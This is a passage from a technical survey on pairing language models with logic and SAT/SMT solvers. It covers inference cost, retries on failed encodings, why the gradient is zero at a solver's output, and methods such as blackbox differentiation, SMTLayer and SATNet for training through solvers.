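The time a user waits is separate from the amount of computation. ConCoRD's stages depend on one another, so the user waits for the total of their times. A server could use its graphics processor for other people's queries while the solver runs on an ordinary processor, so the delay would take up little time on the expensive hardware. But a batch that reaches the 30-second limit delays every answer in it. Ramírez and Alvarez note that a machine with enough memory can sample several answers in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. A solver, by contrast, cannot start until the model has finished the encoding.

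### When the search takes most of the time

In the worst case, a solver's running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each added variable doubles the search time and a problem with 20 variables takes a millisecond, then one with 30 variables takes a second, one with 40 takes 17 minutes, and one with 50 takes 12 days. Practical problems usually have structure that lets the solver avoid this growth.

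In hardware verification, engineers use solvers to check that a chip design can never violate a stated property. *NeuroAbs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites statements of the design in a simpler form, so that the solver has less to search through. For a design called Flute, this cut the time needed to reach a given search depth from 23,600 seconds to 5,669, a saving of almost five hours. The model took 3.70 seconds on average to rewrite a statement. The search was the slow part here and the language model sped it up, the reverse of the situation in ConCoRD.

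Other systems make heavy use of both. *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (2026) tests a program that alternates between a language model and an SMT solver on problems about recursively defined objects. It averaged about 100 seconds per solved task, slower than solvers on their own, but with a limit of 1,200 seconds per task it solved 232 more tasks than the solver cvc5. Averaging only over solved tasks makes a solver look faster if it fails on the hard ones.

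When a system alternates like this under a time limit, long model outputs can leave too little time for the search. In *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026), a language model guides an SMT solver over several rounds, again with 1,200 seconds per problem. DeepSeek-V3.2-reasoner averaged 8,439 tokens per reply and often took close to 600 seconds, which left time for at most two rounds. It solved fewer problems than Gemini 3 Flash despite its stronger reasoning, because Gemini averaged 553 tokens per reply and could go through more rounds. The ten-minute wait matters more than the price of the tokens, since a reply of 8,439 tokens costs about a third of a cent at $0.40 per million output tokens, the price that *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* lists for DeepSeek-v3.2.

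A time limit, like the ones in ConCoRD, keeps the search from running too long, but then the solver sometimes returns no answer, or one that it has not shown to be the best.

### Failed encodings and retries

In the translation design, a query can also take more compute when the model's encoding does not run and the system has to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the system needs 1/r attempts on average. That is about 1.06 attempts at r = 0.94 and 100 at r = 0.01.

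In practice, attempts are not independent, because a model that fails to encode a problem correctly will often fail again on the same problem. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o up to ten attempts at each of 1,319 arithmetic problems, returning the error message after each failure. The model wrote in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the interpreter searches for a solution. With no worked example in the prompt, 49% of the answers were right with one attempt, 63% with up to two and 71% with up to ten. For 80 problems, all ten attempts failed to run, so about 800 model calls produced no answer.

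Providing one worked example raised accuracy more than allowing nine retries did, to 73% on the first attempt and 78% with ten attempts. GPT-4o reached 75% on the first attempt and 76% with ten when it used Python instead of Prolog and had no example, probably because its training data contained far more Python.

Many failures are trivial. In the tests in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), the model's most common fault was leaving out the markers that should surround its formula, and the second most common was an error when the generated program ran. The model can avoid some mistakes by writing a short program that produces the clauses, but the conversion to clauses can then become a bottleneck. For instance, the simplest encoding turns the statement that exactly one of 100 options holds into 4,951 clauses.

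*NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) tackles failed encodings by having a fixed program write the solver code instead of the model. The model breaks a sentence into its outermost logical connective and the parts it connects, then does the same to each part until only simple statements remain. The program then converts the resulting tree into solver code. Putra and colleagues replaced Logic-LM's original translation step with NL2Logic and tested 13 models on two sets of problems. Between 1% and 94% of the encodings ran with the original step, depending on the model and the problems, compared with 99% in every case with NL2Logic.

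Splitting sentences into parts saves retries but takes more model calls per sentence, whereas Logic-LM translates a whole problem in one call. One example sentence describes Rina as either a student and unaware that caffeine is a drug, or not a student and aware of it. It contains an "or", two "ands", two negations and four simple statements, so the model has to handle at least nine pieces. The parser also sometimes wasted computation in an endless loop, rewriting "John is unable to walk" as the negation of "John is not unable to walk", then rewriting that as another negation, and so on.

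In a separate test, the smallest model produced well-formed formulas for only 66% of the sentences in FOLIO, the harder set, so the 99% does not hold for every sentence on its own. Logic-LM's repair step may account for part of the result.

An encoding that runs can still be wrong, so papers such as *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) report both the share of encodings that run and the share of those that give the right answer. Among the NL2Logic encodings that ran, between 37% and 91% gave the right answer on ProofWriter, but only 26% to 41% did on FOLIO, where guessing among the three labels would get about a third right. A system can therefore make very few retries and still be wrong most of the time.

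Repair by fixed rules takes less computation than asking the model again. In Ramírez and Alvarez's system, a program corrects common slips, such as "A before B" where the source sentence plainly puts B first. On the ordering puzzles mentioned above, this raised the share of encodings that ran from 61% to 98% and accuracy from 27.5% to 93.3%. The repairs needed no further model calls, and the average time stayed at about 11 seconds. The rules work this well because the notation has only a few kinds of condition, such as "before" and "position". A richer logic allows more kinds of mistake, and fewer of them have an obvious correction.

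A limit on retries rules out few solutions in some fields. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) reports that fewer than 7% of the problems that a language model helped to solve needed more than 20 rounds. Extra attempts barely help on harder translation work. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested models on formalising a logic textbook. The best pass rate on one group of tasks was 20.3%, and no model reached 26% even with three tries.

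### A language model inside the search

The systems so far call the language model before the solver or in turns with it. Logitext, which Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, introduced, makes the model part of the search itself. It is meant for documents that are only partly logical, such as a content policy under which a message is disruptive if

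C1 and C2 and (C3 or C4 or C5)

C1 stands for "the message addresses a group", C2 for "ethnicity, gender or a similar trait defines the group", and the other three for bias, violence and genocide. Z3 can evaluate the "ands" and "ors", but only a language model can judge whether a message is biased.

Logitext classifies a message by having the language model judge each clause and then evaluating the formula, which takes a manageable amount of compute. Writing test messages that fit the policy is harder. Z3 finds a combination of truth values that satisfies the formula, the language model writes a message to match, and further model calls check the message against each clause. If any clause's truth value doesn't match, the model revises the message and the checks start again. After a fixed number of failed rounds, Logitext rules out that combination and Z3 finds another.

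The formula above has seven satisfying combinations. The longest policy that Oh and colleagues tested has 22 clauses, so one round can take a draft and 22 checks. There may also be a great many combinations to try. They write that the drafting step alone may run "many thousands of times". Logitext stores earlier drafts for reuse, but this brought only a modest gain.

Oh and colleagues gave each system 3,000 seconds to cover as many combinations as possible. Z3 proposed combinations much faster than a language model could, but most of the time spent writing messages to match them went to model calls. This slowed GPT-5 nano, a small, fast model, less than it slowed GPT-5. When GPT-5 had to list the valid combinations without a solver, it missed more than 99% of those that Z3 found.

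### When a solver makes a query cheaper

Whether a solver adds time and tokens at inference depends on what it replaces. A one-line answer from the model nearly always takes less of both than an encoding for the solver. On their extended set of ordering puzzles, Ramírez and Alvarez measured 3.57 seconds and 259 tokens for a direct answer from Qwen3-4B, against 11.32 seconds and 703 tokens with the solver. But only 32% of the direct answers were right. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers and take a majority vote. The table compares the solver with a vote over five samples. Accuracy is in percent, and tokens and seconds are averages per puzzle.

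| Puzzles (Qwen3-4B) | Five samples: accuracy | Tokens | Seconds | With solver: accuracy | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, "A comes before B" | 70.0 | 839 | 11.57 | 98.3 | 550 | 8.27 |
| Public, pairwise order only | 86.7 | 973 | 9.41 | 96.7 | 494 | 6.55 |
| Public, extended with fixed positions | 28.3 | 619 | 16.54 | 93.3 | 703 | 11.32 |
| Generated, rules about whole groups | 83.3 | 1,411 | 14.14 | 81.7 | 850 | 16.07 |

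The solver saved time in three of the four rows and tokens in a different three. In the last row it was slower than voting and slightly less accurate, and a direct answer was more accurate than either, at 85.0%. The result also depends on the model. With Gemma-3n-E4B, another small model, the solver took three times as long as a direct answer on the extended puzzles and raised accuracy only from 35.0% to 37.5%.

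The comparison is somewhat unfair to unaided reasoning because Ramírez and Alvarez allowed 128 tokens for each sampled answer but at least 1,024 for an encoding. A model allowed to reason at length might have solved more puzzles while using more compute.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, prove that for a simplified model of language models, some tasks require a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. One such task is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. In their experiments with leading reasoning models, the number of tokens also grew roughly in proportion to the input.

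An encoding also grows with the input, since each condition needs its own line. On this kind of task, a solver saves tokens only if translating a condition takes fewer tokens than reasoning about it. A solver is more likely to save tokens when the problem requires trial and error, because the model would otherwise have to write out its failed attempts, while the encoding stays the same length. Consistent with this, He and Wang found that solvers help when a problem has a large search space and little implicit information, and that verbal step-by-step reasoning is better for short deductions that rely on common sense.

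Tests on combinatorial problems in *MathConstraint* (2026) suggest that solver calls and written reasoning can partly substitute for each other. Claude 4.6 Sonnet solved 18.5% of the problems without tools and 70.5% when it could run Python programs, including solvers. Models that already gave short, direct answers sometimes gained little from tools.

A solver can also make a model call unnecessary. The tool in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* looks for loop invariants, statements that remain true each time a loop in a program runs. When the language model GPT-OSS-120B had to propose all the invariants, 303 of the 414 problems solved required the model. When a symbolic method tried first, it solved 75 problems without the model. The tool still solved 414 problems in total, but only 228 required the model.

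*ReaComp* (2026) takes this furthest, on the task of finding a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. A language model builds a specialised solver once, and the solver then runs without it. One such solver reached 80.4% accuracy with no model calls per task. When a language model handled only the tasks that the solvers could not solve, total token use fell from 68.0 million to 43.5 million, with accuracy still at its peak of 93.9%.

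## Why the gradient is zero at a solver's output

The second objection to solvers concerns training. ConCoRD does not change the language model's weights, but a developer might want to train the model so that the answers are correct after the solver has run. The zero gradient at the solver step makes this difficult.

### A penguin that flies

Suppose a model gives "a penguin is a bird" a probability of 0.95 and "a penguin can fly" a probability of 0.4. Taken separately, its answers are yes and no, and both are right. The NLI model assigns confidence 0.9 to the claim that the first statement entails the second. The underlying rule, that birds can fly, holds for most birds but not for penguins. Calanzone and colleagues use the same rule as a sample of logical notation. The three numbers match those in the sparrow example, so the scores do too, and the solver changes the correct answer about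 flying from no to yes.

Training could correct this by lowering the probability of "a penguin can fly". The table shows the solver's answer for different values of that probability, with the other two numbers fixed. It omits the two sets of answers in which a penguin is not a bird, because the solver never selects them.

| Probability of "can fly" | Score if it can fly | Score if it cannot | Solver's answer |
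|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.9 | cannot fly |
| 0.09 | 1.88 | 1.9 | cannot fly |
| 0.10 | 2.11 | 1.9 | can fly |
| 0.40 | 12.67 | 1.9 | can fly |
| 0.90 | 171 | 1.9 | can fly |

The two scores are equal when 19 × p/(1 − p) = 1.9, which gives p = 1/11, or about 0.091. The answer changes only at this point. Lowering p from 0.40 to 0.39 reduces the winning score from 12.67 to 12.15, but the solver outputs only the answer, which stays the same.

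To write this as a chain of slopes, let y be 1 if the solver answers that penguins fly and 0 if it answers that they do not, and let the error be E = y². As in the earlier toy model, a single weight w sets the probability, p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)). At p = 0.4,

slope of E in w = (slope of E in y) × (slope of y in p) × (slope of p in w) = 2 × 0 × 0.24 = 0

The error is at its maximum, but gradient descent does not change w. The language model's own factor in the chain, 0.24, is usable. If the developer computed the error from the model's probability instead, as −ln(1 − p), the slope would be 1.67 × 0.24 = 0.40. One step of that size would lower p to 0.31, and ten steps computed this way would lower it to 0.088, where the solver's answer becomes right.

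More training examples do not help. The total error over a thousand questions is the sum of a thousand functions of this kind. The sum has more jumps than any one of them, but its slope between jumps is still zero because each function's slope is zero there.

The same problem arises outside language models. In decision-focused learning, a model predicts the costs in an optimisation problem, and its training error measures how good the resulting decision is. For example, a delivery company might predict traffic to plan routes. In *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025) write out the same three factors and find that the middle one is "zero almost everywhere, and nonexistent otherwise".

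### The gradient exists, but it is zero

The paper by Marin Vlastelica Pogančić and others that Calanzone and colleagues cite gives the general argument. In it, Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, define a solver as a function that takes a list of continuous numbers w and returns the cheapest answer y from a finite set Y:

y(w) = the y in Y that minimises cost(w, y)

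In the travelling salesman problem, w contains the distances between cities, and Y contains all possible round trips. In ConCoRD, w contains the clause weights, Y contains the possible sets of answers, and the cost of a set is the total weight of the clauses it violates.

Because Y is finite, y(w) can take only finitely many values, so it is piecewise constant, meaning flat except where it jumps from one value to another. For example, slightly changing the distance between two cities usually leaves the best round trip unchanged, but occasionally replaces it with a very different one.

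As in the sparrow example, the solver receives three clauses with weights 2.94, 0.41 and 2.30 and gives up the one with the smallest weight, here "a penguin cannot fly". Its answer depends only on which weight is smallest, so it would stay the same if the 0.41 rose to almost 2.30 or if all three weights doubled. Sahoo, Paulus and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms*, prove that this holds generally for solvers that minimise a weighted sum. The space of possible weights divides into cones, regions that extend outwards from the origin, and the answer is constant within each cone.

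Inside a cone, the gradient exists and is zero. On the boundary between two cones, the answer jumps, so there is no gradient. Training is very unlikely to land exactly on a boundary, because boundaries have no volume, just as the single point 1/11 has no length. The gradient therefore exists almost everywhere, but Vlastelica and colleagues note that it is "a constant zero and as such is unhelpful for optimization". They stress that this is the main problem, rather than a lack of differentiability.

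Other papers describe the obstacle less precisely. Wilder (2020), in *Learning and Optimization of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers in Neural Networks*, builds on this work but attributes the difficulty to solvers not being differentiable. The larger problem is that a solver's output is flat on both sides of every jump. Missing slopes at the jumps alone would do little harm. ReLU, a function used in many neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. It has no slope at exactly zero, but networks with millions of ReLUs train well because the slope is 1 for positive inputs.

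Wilder also points out that a discrete output makes the error discrete. There are only four possible sets of answers about the penguin, so the error can take at most four values, whichever formula the developer chooses. A more finely graded error would distinguish better between wrong answers, but it would still be flat around each of them.

### Why smooth optimisation is different

Some optimisation problems do have useful gradients. Take the problem of choosing z to minimise z² + qz, where q is an input. At the minimum, the slope of this cost with respect to z is zero, so the solution satisfies

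2z + q = 0

With q = −6, the solution is z = 3. If q changes slightly, the equation must still hold for the new solution, so twice the change in z plus the change in q must be zero. The derivative of z with respect to q is therefore −1/2. Raising q from −6 to −5.9 moves the solution from 3 to 2.95.

This is implicit differentiation, which obtains the slope from the equation that the solution satisfies, without tracing the solver's steps. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) uses it to place a whole optimisation problem inside a neural network. The problems are quadratic programs, which minimise a function made up of squares and products, like the one above, but with many variables and linear constraints. The single equation becomes a system of equations known as the KKT conditions, which describe an optimum under constraints. Differentiating the system gives linear equations for all the slopes.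 The solver has already done most of the computation needed to solve these equations while looking for the optimum, so the gradient takes almost no extra computation. Finding the optimum is slow, though, because the time grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints. In 2017, Amos and Kolter considered about 1,000 variables the practical limit.

Amos and Kolter tested OptNet on 4 × 4 Sudoku. The network was trained on 9,000 puzzles with their solutions but not the rules, and it learned most of the constraints within three passes over the data. A conventional network with ten layers learned the training puzzles but did much worse on new ones. OptNet can learn a discrete puzzle because its output is continuous. It gives each cell a number for each possible digit, and the program picks the digit with the largest number only at the end.

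Amos and Kolter prove that such a solution has a gradient almost everywhere if the objective curves upwards in every direction and none of the equality constraints is redundant. This gradient can still be zero. If the small problem above also required z ≤ 2, the solution would be 2 for both q = −6 and q = −5.9, and its gradient with respect to q would be zero.

Sahoo and colleagues explain that in a linear problem, where the objective is a weighted sum, the best solution lies at a corner of the region the constraints allow. As the weights change, it stays there until another corner gives a lower sum. MaxSAT behaves the same way. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the four sets of answers about the penguin are the corners of a square.

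*Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show what happens when a linear problem becomes smooth. In the original problem, a solver chooses a number u between 0 and 1 to minimise c × u. The best choice is u = 1 if c is negative and u = 0 if c is positive. The true value of c is 4, but the solver has to use a model's prediction of it. Any negative prediction leads the solver to pick u = 1, which makes the true value of c × u 4 higher than its minimum. Any positive prediction leads it to pick u = 0, which is optimal. The excess over the minimum is therefore constant on each side of zero, so its gradient with respect to the prediction is zero there.

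Adding 3u² to the cost replaces the jump with a ramp, so the solver returns u = −c/6 for predictions c between −6 and 0. A prediction of −3 gives u = 0.5 and an extra cost of 2. The slope there is nonzero, so gradient descent can raise the prediction and reduce that cost. For a prediction of −8, the solver still returns u = 1 and the slope is still zero, so gradient descent cannot correct a prediction that far off.

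A stronger smoothing term widens the ramp but distorts the answer. Mandi and colleagues also simulated choosing the most valuable item from a list of 5 to 100. With a smoothing strength below 1, the smoothed choice was practically the same as the exact one, and the gradient of the extra cost was zero. At a strength of 1.05 the smoothed choice had begun to differ from the exact one, and at 5 it was very different. In these tests, the gradient was useful only when smoothing had made the solver's answer inexact.

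### Why finite differences fail

A developer can also estimate a slope without calculus by changing an input slightly, running the program again and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. This method, called finite differences, works even when the developer knows nothing about how the program operates.

For the penguin, raising the probability from 0.40 to 0.41 changes nothing, so the estimate is zero, which is the correct slope. Any larger step upwards, even to a probability of 1, also gives zero. A step downwards has an effect only if it is larger than 0.309. With a step of 0.31, the error falls from 1 to 0 and the estimated slope is about 3.2. With a step of 0.40, the estimate is 2.5. These nonzero estimates give the right direction, but their size depends on the step, and the developer cannot tell in advance how large a step is needed.

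Finite differences also require a separate solver call for each input. ConCoRD's solver takes up to 0.6 seconds on a BeliefBank batch of about 149 beliefs. Running it again for each belief would take up to 90 seconds per batch, or about two hours for one pass through all 85 entities, compared with less than a minute to solve each batch once. Training usually takes many passes. Vlastelica and colleagues deliberately made their experimental problems too large for this approach, with up to 1,104 inputs. Their method builds a substitute gradient from one extra solver call.

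Mitchell and colleagues tuned ConCoRD's β and λ by trial and error, without gradients. This is practical for a few numbers, but not for the 770 million weights in Macaw-Large.

### Two more breaks when the model writes text

ConCoRD passes probabilities to the solver, so for yes/no questions the chain of derivatives breaks only at the solver. In the translation design, the model writes an encoding as text, so the chain runs from the model's weights to token probabilities, then to tokens, a formula, and finally the solver's answer. This chain breaks at the tokens and the formula as well as at the solver.

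Token probabilities change smoothly with the weights, but the program has to pick one token. Suppose the model is translating "the minivan is newer than the convertible" and gives the correct symbol ">" a probability of 0.7 and "<" 0.3. If the program always takes the more likely symbol, the text stays the same until the probabilities cross at 0.5.

The jump remains when tokens are sampled at random. Sahoo and colleagues describe a standard way to sample, which is to add a random number to each token's score and take the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its own probability. In the example, the scores could be 0.85 for ">" and 0 for "<". If the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.5, the totals are 1.05 and 1.5, and the program writes "<". Raising the score of ">" by 0.1 raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.72,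 but with the same random numbers the program still writes "<". For any given draw, the slope of the text with respect to the scores is therefore zero.

This break in the gradient occurs whenever a model sends text to another program, such as a calculator or a search engine, not just a logic solver. It would remain even if the solver's output varied smoothly with its input. Ordinary next-token training avoids it because the error depends on the probability of the correct token, which can be computed without sampling a token.

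The parser, the part of a solver that reads the encoding, needs definite symbols. It cannot read a symbol that is 70% ">" and 30% "<", so a developer can't get a nonzero gradient by passing it the probabilities. It also accepts or rejects the formula as a whole, so an encoding with nine correct conditions and one missing bracket gets no answer, just as random characters would. Training schemes can likewise give no credit for a nearly correct encoding. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a language model that translates optimisation problems into formal models gets zero reward for any that the solver cannot parse.

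A parser either accepts an encoding or rejects it, and how often it rejects one depends on the notation. Pan and colleagues warned in 2023 that models may struggle with notations with an intricate grammar, because a few examples in the prompt are not enough to explain the rules. Results in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* suggest that notation still matters for newer models. Without step-by-step reasoning, gpt-oss-120b made no syntax errors in CPMpy or PySAT, two Python libraries for stating constraints. Its syntax error rate was 11.1% in DIMACS, a bare numerical format for SAT solvers, and 16.7% in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics.

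Logic-LM sends error messages back to the model, and *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) tests the same design with different notations. A message may point to the faulty line, which helps the model on its next attempt. But the message is text and provides no gradient, so it doesn't change the model's weights, and the model may make the same mistake on the next problem.

These breaks limit how much a better gradient for the solver could help. The substitute gradient from Vlastelica and colleagues applies to solvers with continuous inputs, such as ConCoRD's clause weights. In Logic-LM's vehicle puzzle, the solver receives "minivan > convertible", which contains no number to adjust. Even when an encoding contains a number, as in "Alex has 5 more than Stan", the model produced the 5 by choosing a token.

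### Training without a gradient through the solver

The zero gradient prevents training the model by backpropagating the error from an unmodified solver's output through the solver. "Not possible", one of the two claims in the training objection, is accurate for that procedure but too strong for training in general. Even the paper that Calanzone and colleagues cite in support describes the obstacle in order to get around it.

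If the right outputs are known, the developer can train the model on them directly and leave the solver out. For the penguin, this means lowering the model's own probability of "can fly", as in the ten steps above. In the translation design, it means next-token training on correct encodings. Pan and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on artificial examples generated with solvers. *SAT-RL* (2026) starts with a model already fine-tuned on examples, then trains it to call solvers such as Z3. This approach needs the right output for every training problem, and a correct encoding takes more work to produce than a correct final answer.

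When only the final answer is known, the developer can have the model write several encodings, run each through the solver, and train the model to raise the probability of those that led to the right answer. This policy gradient method needs the slope of each token's probability, which exists, but not the slope of the solver's answer. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026), for example, updates the model using only the model's generated text, the solver's results and the known answers.

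A score of this kind carries less information than a useful gradient, which would show which way to move each input and how strongly the error responds. In *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, the reward for the answer depends on whether the complete encoding gives the right result. An encoding with one wrong condition out of ten therefore gets no more of that reward than one with all ten wrong, and the score does not show which condition to change. *SAT-RL* reduces the problem slightly by adding a separate reward of 0.1 for a solver call that runs without compilation errors. This helps a model learn to write encodings that the parser accepts, but an encoding that wrongly states that penguins fly can also get this reward.

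## Substitute gradients and smooth stand-ins for the solver

Training on rewards avoids the zero gradient because it needs no gradient through the solver. Several research groups have instead kept backpropagation and replaced the zero with a more useful value. Some leave the solver unchanged and make up a gradient for the backward pass, called a substitute gradient. Others replace the solver with a relaxation, a smooth problem that resembles the discrete one and has its own gradient.

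### Blackbox differentiation

Blackbox differentiation, the method of Vlastelica and colleagues, works with any solver that minimises a weighted sum, and the developer does not need to see the solver's code. Once the solver has turned the costs w into a solution y and the program has computed the error, the backward pass has three steps:

1. Take the slope of the error with respect to each entry of y, multiply it by a chosen positive number λ, and add the result to w.
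2. Run the solver again on the shifted costs to get a second solution, y_λ.
3. Return −(1/λ)(y − y_λ) as the gradient of the error with respect to w.

The shift raises the costs of the harmful parts of the solution. If the solver then finds a different solution, the difference between the two shows which costs to raise and which to lower.

In the penguin example, the solver returns the wrong answer, that penguins fly. Its solution has three entries, each 0 or 1, for whether a penguin is a bird, whether it can fly, and whether the answers violate the rule that birds fly. The costs of these entries are −2.944, 0.405 and 2.303, the negative logarithms of ConCoRD's factors. The solver returns (1, 1, 0), which has a total cost of −2.539. The right solution, (1, 0, 1), has a total cost of −0.641. This time the error is the second entry itself, so its slope is 1 in that entry and 0 in the others.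 The table shows the second solver call for two values of λ.

| λ | Shifted cost of "can fly" | Total if it can fly | Total if it cannot | Gradient returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.405 | −1.539 | −0.641 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 2.405 | −0.539 | −0.641 | (0, −0.5, 0.5) |

With λ = 1 the solution stays the same and the gradient is still zero. With λ = 2 the solution changes, so the gradient is no longer zero, and gradient descent raises the cost of flying and lowers the cost of breaking the rule. Five steps of size 0.4, applied directly to the costs, bring them to 1.405 and 1.303, and the solver's answer becomes right. In ConCoRD's terms, the probability of "a penguin can fly" has dropped from 0.40 to 0.20 and the confidence in the rule from 0.90 to 0.73. In a real system the gradient would then change the weights of the two models, and a weaker rule might also change the answers about other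 birds.

Vlastelica and colleagues prove that the formula is the true gradient of a continuous function that stays close to the real error. For the penguin, the error depends on the gap between the penalty for breaking the rule and the penalty for flying, which starts at 1.898. The real error jumps from 0 to 1 as the gap passes zero. The continuous function rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the gap grows from 0 to λ, then stays flat. A gap of 1.898 is on the flat part when λ is 1 and on the slope when λ is 2.

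A larger λ therefore gives a useful gradient for more wrong answers but follows the real error less closely. Vlastelica and colleagues found that the exact value of λ mattered little. They suggest making the shift about as large as the costs, and used λ values of roughly 10 to 20 in their experiments. Their method approximates only the backward pass, so the solver's answer stays exact, unlike with the smoothing in the previous section.

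### Training on right solutions alone

Vlastelica and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with 10,000 training examples for each. In one, a neural network receives pictures of national flags and places each flag at a point on a globe. The solver Gurobi then finds the shortest round trip through the points. The training label gives the shortest round trip through the countries' capitals, but not the capitals' locations. The network still learned positions that matched the real ones for ten capitals in Southeast Asia and Australia.

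In one of the other two tasks, the network estimates how hard each square of a game map is to cross, and a solver finds the easiest route. In the other, the network reads handwritten digits, and a solver pairs them so that the total weight of the pairs is as low as possible. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each system solved optimally. ResNet18 is a standard image network that had to produce the solution without a solver.

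| Task | Size | Network with solver | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route | 12 × 12 squares | 96.0 | 23.0 |
| Cheapest route | 30 × 30 squares | 94.0 | 0.0 |
| Shortest round trip | 5 capitals | 99.2 | 1.9 |
| Shortest round trip | 40 capitals | 96.7 | 0.0 |
| Pairing digits | 4 × 4 digits | 98.3 | 92.5 |
| Pairing digits | 24 × 24 digits | 92.1 | 0.0 |

Each model trained in under two hours on one machine, and the solver took most of that time only for the large round trips. ResNet18 got at least 95% of the training problems right, so it had memorised them. ResNet18 has no built-in route-finding method, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of a solver than for the quality of this gradient. But the results show that a network can learn a solver's inputs from its correct outputs.

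*Optimizing Rank-based Metrics with Blackbox Differentiation* (Rolínek, Musil and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to ranking pictures by relevance. The method suits ranking because the correct ranks minimise the sum of each score times its rank. For scores of 3, 1 and 2, the ranks 1, 3 and 2 give a sum of 10, and every other order gives more. A sorting routine can therefore serve as the solver, and calling it twice takes very little time.

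Rolínek and colleagues also ran into a weakness of the method. Once a relevant picture scores even slightly above all the irrelevant ones, the error is zero and training stops improving the scores. The penguin example has the same problem. After the five steps, the right solution only narrowly beats the wrong one, −1.641 to −1.539, and a small change to the model could reverse the answer. To fix this, Rolínek and colleagues lower the scores of relevant pictures and raise those of irrelevant ones during training, so that the model has to rank them correctly by a margin.

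### Fewer solver calls, or more

Blackbox differentiation needs two solver calls for every training example. Identity, a method from Sahoo and colleagues, needs only one and has no λ to choose. It takes the slope of the error with respect to each entry of the solution, reverses its sign and returns it as the gradient for the corresponding cost. For the penguin it returns (0, −1, 0). Descent again raises the cost of flying but leaves the rule's cost unchanged, because only a second solution would show that a flightless penguin violates the rule. Five steps of 0.4 raise the cost of flying to 2.405, just above the 2.303 at which the answer changes.

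Sahoo and colleagues prove that sufficiently small steps of this kind reach a solution with a lower error whenever one exists, provided that a straight line describes the error well. The proof covers changing the costs directly, but in practice the gradient changes the weights of a network that produces the costs, and part of that gradient can be useless. For instance, doubling every cost doesn't change the solution, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a ranking. Updates in these directions can outweigh the useful ones or make training unstable. Sahoo and colleagues therefore standardise the costs before passing them to the solver, by subtracting the average or scaling the list to a fixed length, which removes the useless part of the gradient. They also add random noise to the costs, which has a similar effect to the margin that Rolínek and colleagues use. With these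 additions, Identity performed about as well as more complicated methods on several tasks, including image retrieval.

A third approach adds random noise to the costs, solves the problem several times and averages the answers. Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) describe this as smoothing by random perturbation in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*. Suppose the cost of flying is 0.405 and the noise added to it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. Then 82.9% of runs return the answer that penguins fly. If the cost rises to 0.505, that share falls to 81.6%. The average changes smoothly even though each single answer still jumps. A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of the average's slope, and every run is a full solver call.

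### SMTLayer: learning from a contradiction

These methods use only the solver's solutions. When an SMT solver finds that a set of conditions is contradictory, it can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset that is contradictory on its own. Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues built SMTLayer, a network component that uses this core to compute a gradient, in *Grounding Neural Inference with Satisfiability Modulo Theories*.

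In one test of SMTLayer, the system has to add two handwritten digits. A neural network reads each image and outputs the digit in binary, and Z3, which is given the rules of addition, computes the sum. The training data includes the correct sums but no labels for the individual images. Suppose the images show 3 and 5, but the network reads 3 and 6. Z3 returns 9, and the label is 8. In the backward pass, SMTLayer has Z3 check whether the two readings are compatible with a sum of 8. They are not, and one possible core contains only the last binary digit of each reading, because 3 is odd and 6 is even, so their sum cannot be even. SMTLayer returns slopes that push these two binary digits towards their opposites, and slopes of zero for the other digits.

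Only the push on the 6 is right. The network's mistake can't be identified from the label, since 2 + 6 is also 8. Training can still succeed because the network reads the same digits in many other sums, and SMTLayer reinforces the readings when their sum is right. Wang and colleagues prove convergence only for problems in which each answer is compatible with exactly one reading, and only for a variant of SMTLayer that uses weighted constraints. That variant keeps the network's most confident readings and changes the others. It showed no advantage in the tests, so they trained with the simpler version.

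SMTLayer learned to add digits shown as images from training examples in which both digits were always the same, such as 4 + 4. It then got 98.1% of sums right when tested on all pairs. It scored 86.1% on a text puzzle in which three people each accuse or defend someone, and the system has to identify the one who is guilty and lying. It scored only 25.4% when the network received a whole handwritten equation as one picture instead of separate digits. Two of the numbers in each training equation were always equal, and the network had learned that pattern.

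The developer has to write the rules for SMTLayer, and the network and Z3 can exchange only true/false values. Z3 also runs on a CPU, so it cannot process a large batch of examples in parallel as a GPU does.

### SATNet: a smooth version of MaxSAT

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) replaces the solver instead. It turns each true/false variable into an arrow of length one in a space with many dimensions, where one fixed arrow represents "true". If θ is the angle between a variable's arrow and the fixed one, the variable is true with probability 1 − θ/180°. This probability is 1 when the two arrows point in the same direction, 0.5 when they are at a right angle, and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

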